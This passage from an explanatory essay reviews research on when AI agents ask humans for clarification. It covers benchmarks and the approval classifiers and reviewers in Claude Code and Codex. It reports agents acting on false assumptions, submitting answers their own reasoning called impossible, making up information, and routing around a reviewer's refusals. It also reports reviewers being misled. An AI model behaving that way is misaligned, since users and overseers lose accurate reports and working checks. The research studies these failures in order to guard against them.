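| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 queries |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 queries |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 queries |
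| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 queries |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 queries |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would ask more than half the time even if it were always right, which can't be justified however bad a mistake would be. For the cracked kettle, where a mistake is 20 times as bad as a query, the right threshold is 95%. GPT-5-mini would issue refunds far too readily, and Mixtral 8x7B would ask the manager too often. It's hard to guess a model's threshold from its size and family, since the two GPT-5 models differ by 38 percentage points. The thresholds are only rough summaries, because some models didn't ask steadily less as accuracy rose.

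DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model asked as often without the signal as it had when the signal indicated 90% accuracy, they took 90% as its self-estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that removing the signal changes only a model's estimate of its accuracy. A model might also become more cautious because it has less information, which would make the inferred self-estimate too low.

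The models' confidence was largely unrelated to their caution. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but also one of the two highest thresholds for acting without asking. A designer therefore could not predict how often a model would ask from its confidence alone.

Stating the costs of errors and queries helped more when the model also used extended reasoning. Two models were told that a wrong action cost four times as much as a query, so they should act only when the action is more than 75% likely to be right. Without the stated costs or extended reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking 62.0% of the time. Stating the costs raised this to 63.9%. Extended reasoning alone left it at 61.9%, because the model predicted better but also asked less often. Both together raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the costs, 73.2% with extended reasoning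 and 87.1% with both.

Fine-tuning did even better, at least in tests. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake, and compare the result with the cost of a query. The trained model chose correctly almost 100% of the time, even on the film task, which it hadn't been trained on.

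Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to estimate its own accuracy and invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. If a mistake is as bad as 50 queries, the model should ask whenever its accuracy is below 98%, so all these invented figures lead it to ask, which is usually right. If a mistake is as bad as four queries, the threshold is 75%, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

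A shop could supply the missing estimate from its records, at least for common requests. Two hundred approved refunds for damaged items are enough to give the agent evidence about how to handle a damaged kettle, but not about how to handle a request from a customer who was in hospital.

### Noticing that something is missing

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prompted the model each time to choose whether to act or hand over the decision. But an agent partway through a long task usually has to notice for itself that there is something to ask. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They work for Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that more training data might fix.

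Leading models could usually solve the original tasks, and human annotators then planted three to five "blockers" in each. Of these, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. For example, one database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asked about schools in northern California but named southern ones. The annotators rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve with a common default or by searching the files.

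Many of the blockers become apparent only once the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task and ask questions but couldn't inspect the database, its questions covered 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it had full access.

The agents could question a simulated colleague, another language model that had a list of the blockers and their answers. It gave the answer if a question targeted a blocker, and always replied "irrelevant question" if the question was irrelevant or too broad. The simulated colleague was probably less helpful than a person, because a real manager would often work out what a vague question meant.

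Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision P, the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall R, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R/(P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The score penalizes agents that never ask and agents that ask constantly, but it doesn't account for how much trouble a question or a mistake causes. An agent with the best Ask-F1 could still ask too rarely when mistakes are expensive, as with $900 cameras.

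The models solved 75% to 89% of all tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had full information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The table shows database and programming tasks separately and includes recall for the runs in which the models could ask.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: may ask | Database: recall | Programming: full information | Programming: may ask | Programming: recall |
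|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |

The fall in solved tasks makes the models' judgement look worse than it was, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If a database task has four blockers, which is about average, and an agent has an independent 62% chance of asking about each, it asks about all four in only 15% of attempts. At least one of three attempts would then succeed 38% of the time, which is the score Opus 4.6 got. The exact match is partly luck, since blockers in the same task are unlikely to be independent. Recall is a better guide than the number of solved tasks to how often an agent notices a gap, and even at the best recall, more than a third of the blockers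 went unresolved.

The benchmark also includes only gaps where guessing almost always fails. In ordinary work, many guesses are harmless, and an agent that asked every time would be a nuisance. So the results don't show how often these agents go wrong in everyday use.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked few questions and worked confidently from false assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column that, according to its instructions, didn't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions per database task, more than half of them irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, or that the task was impossible, but submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues found this in 45% of one category of its failures, though that category contained only 20 runs, in which the agent couldn't ask questions. When it could ask, the figure was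 still 40%, which suggests that detecting uncertainty and acting on it are separate skills.

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had asked about. Even without the final reward, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a new blocker. After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 test tasks. It also improved, though less, on the type it hadn't trained on. However, every task had at least three blockers, so the model could have learned to expect them, and the results don't show that it would refrain from asking when nothing was missing.

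### How much depends on the instructions?

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026), a follow-up to HiL-Bench, tested commercial coding agents with their default settings. The agents rarely asked questions, partly because some harnesses discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started to write code. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 3%.

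The researchers then added a tool for asking questions and detailed instructions on when to use it. The best version raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. When instructed that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail, Codex went from an average of 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7. The same wording added only 0.9 questions for Claude Code. Claude Code did better when the instructions stopped it from treating patterns in the existing code as answers.

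GPT-5.5 had therefore been acting as though each question carried a large penalty, and an instruction changed that. Its low default scores don't mean that it was unable to find the gaps. But telling an agent that it will fail unless it asks works well only when every task has hidden gaps. A refund agent given that instruction would ask the manager about every kettle, even when it already had the information it needed.

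Later models did not do much better on the original test. On the leaderboard for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27.7% of tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 24.3%. The difference is smaller than the margin of error, and they share first place with two other models.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions and in about 20% on average with incomplete ones. They asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete cases in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions but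 worst with incomplete ones.

The agents often couldn't finish a task without a clear goal, but without the constraints they finished as many tasks as before and broke one of the unstated rules in every task they finished. The design partly explains this, since an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it has never seen. But some of these rules protected credentials and private profiles, and a careful employee might ask before opening those. Similarly, if nobody had told the refund agent that refunds above $500 need a signature, it could pay for the camera without meeting any obstacle that would prompt it to ask.

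Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing constraints, because the agents rarely asked about them.

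An agent should also avoid asking for information it could look up. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and Andre, 2026) tested this with a simulated in-car assistant. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, some tasks contain an ambiguity that the assistant should ask the user about only if it can't resolve it from the available information. Leading reasoning models passed fewer than half of these tasks, mainly because they acted too soon. Other tasks lacked a necessary tool or piece of information, and the models often made something up instead of admitting that they couldn't do what the user wanted.

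Success on one attempt often didn't carry over to the next. *Policy as Code* (2026) explains that the benchmark's headline score counts a task only if the agent passes all three trials. HiL-Bench requires only one success in three. The stricter rule is closer to what a manager needs, because she won't be satisfied with an agent that asks about a suspicious refund one day and pays an identical one the next.

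### Approving actions in the user's place

Some coding products now use a second model to decide whether the agent may take a risky action. The second model judges whether the user has authorized the action, so it serves as an explicit model of the expert, and the product acts on its judgment instead of asking the user.

Anthropic uses such a classifier in the auto mode of Claude Code. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about those before deciding whether to block them. In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The fast filter alone let through 6.6% of these unauthorized actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless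 ones.

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A refund agent could make the same mistake by taking the manager's instruction to "sort out" a customer's complaint as permission to pay $900.

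Anthropic later compared the classifier with 1,053 people in a test of approval fatigue. The people blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, and the classifier blocked 89%. But people whose attention has lapsed are a low standard, and Anthropic had said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Sessions return to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

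Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on purpose-built tasks that reportedly found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did.

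*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the reviewer checks only actions that would reach outside it. In an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, compared with the 720 times it would have asked under manual approval.

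The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security, since testers found ways to mislead it, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. They also report that, in a sample of real traffic, it approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of safety, because users who approve nearly everything will also have approved some actions they should have refused.
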